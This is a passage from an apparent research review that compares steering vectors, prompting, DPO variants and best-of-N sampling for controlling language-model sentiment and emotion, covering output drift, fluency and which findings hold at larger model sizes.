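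Prompting was harder to adjust than a steering vector. Asking for a more intense emotion raised the success rate of a plain instruction only from 74.6% to 77.5%. Increasing the strength of a vector at two middle layers from 3 to 5 raised its success rate from 50.3% to 74.5%, but fluency fell from 4.8 to 4.3. A user who needs fine control over strength may therefore prefer a vector or a sampling method with an adjustable β.

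Banayeeanzade and colleagues also tested safety, truthfulness, fairness and ethics. Steering models toward joy made them less able to resist false claims in a prompt, less careful about privacy and more biased in their preferences. Steering them toward anger made them more toxic but less likely to leak private information. None of the sentiment comparisons measured such effects. Joy is close to positive sentiment, so a model steered to write positive reviews could have similar problems that its sentiment score would not reveal.

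### How far a steering vector moves the model

The length of a steering vector is a poor measure of drift, as Entesari and colleagues show for vectors that act just before the model chooses a token. For a small vector, the drift at that token is approximately half the variance of the resulting changes in token scores, with each token weighted by its original probability.

Suppose the original model gives "long" a probability of 0.40, "watchable" 0.48 and "surprisingly" 0.12. A vector that adds 1 to the score of "long" causes about 0.12 nats of drift. Adding 1 to the score of "surprisingly" causes about 0.08, and adding 1 to all three changes nothing. Two vectors of the same length can therefore cause different amounts of drift. Entesari and colleagues use this result to penalise drift directly, but a fixed vector at a chosen strength has no such penalty.

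The method was tested on four models with about 1 to 14 billion parameters. It achieved a higher average reward than the alternatives in six of seven combinations of model and task, and its outputs were about as varied and coherent as those from best-of-N. This extends the evidence for steering frozen models to larger sizes, but the tasks involved general preferences and programming rather than sentiment.

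### Broader tests of prompting

AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues, tests whether a method can make a model include a given concept in its answers. On Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, prompting worked best and fine-tuning came second. Several popular ways of steering hidden states did much worse.

A follow-up, *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025), introduced RePS, which trains such steering on preference pairs. RePS raises the probability of answers that contain the concept relative to answers that do not, and also learns to suppress the concept. On Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, it did better than steering trained by ordinary text prediction and came closer to prompting without surpassing it. When used to suppress a concept, RePS resisted hostile prompts that defeated a plain instruction. Preference training may therefore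 still be useful when users have a reason to work around the steering.

Prompting also depends on earlier fine-tuning. Chat models follow a request for a positive review because their developers trained them to follow instructions, often with preference data. Prompting's success on these models shows that a separate training run for each attribute may be unnecessary, but it does not show that changing the weights is ineffective.

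### Which results hold at larger sizes

The evidence about DPO reaches very different model sizes, depending on the claim:

| Finding | Largest model in the comparison with DPO |
|---|---|
| Best-of-N gains more positive sentiment at equal drift | GPT-2 |
| ODPO, TDPO and DiscoPOP have better sentiment frontiers | GPT-2 Large |
| TRACE keeps more variety of wording | Gemma-2B |
| Search with a small guide reaches almost the same sentiment score | Llama-3-8B |
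| Prompting expresses emotions more reliably | Llama-3.1-8B, with a similar pattern at 70B |

The last two findings held when model size changed, although they rest on comparisons with weak DPO baselines. Researchers have yet to test the first two on large chat models. The upper bound on best-of-N's drift holds for a model of any size, but how close DPO can come to best-of-N depends on training, which may work better or worse in a larger model.

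An instruction could also reduce the need for further steering. If it raises the share of positive reviews from 50% to 90%, best-of-2 returns a positive review 99% of the time, compared with 94% for best-of-4 without the instruction. The prompted model could also serve as the starting point for DPO.

A fair test at this scale would have to count the drift that the instruction causes. This is easy to measure, because the same model can calculate a review's probability with and without the instruction. None of the sentiment comparisons included this measurement, so it is unknown whether prompting produces more positive sentiment than DPO or sampling for the same amount of drift.
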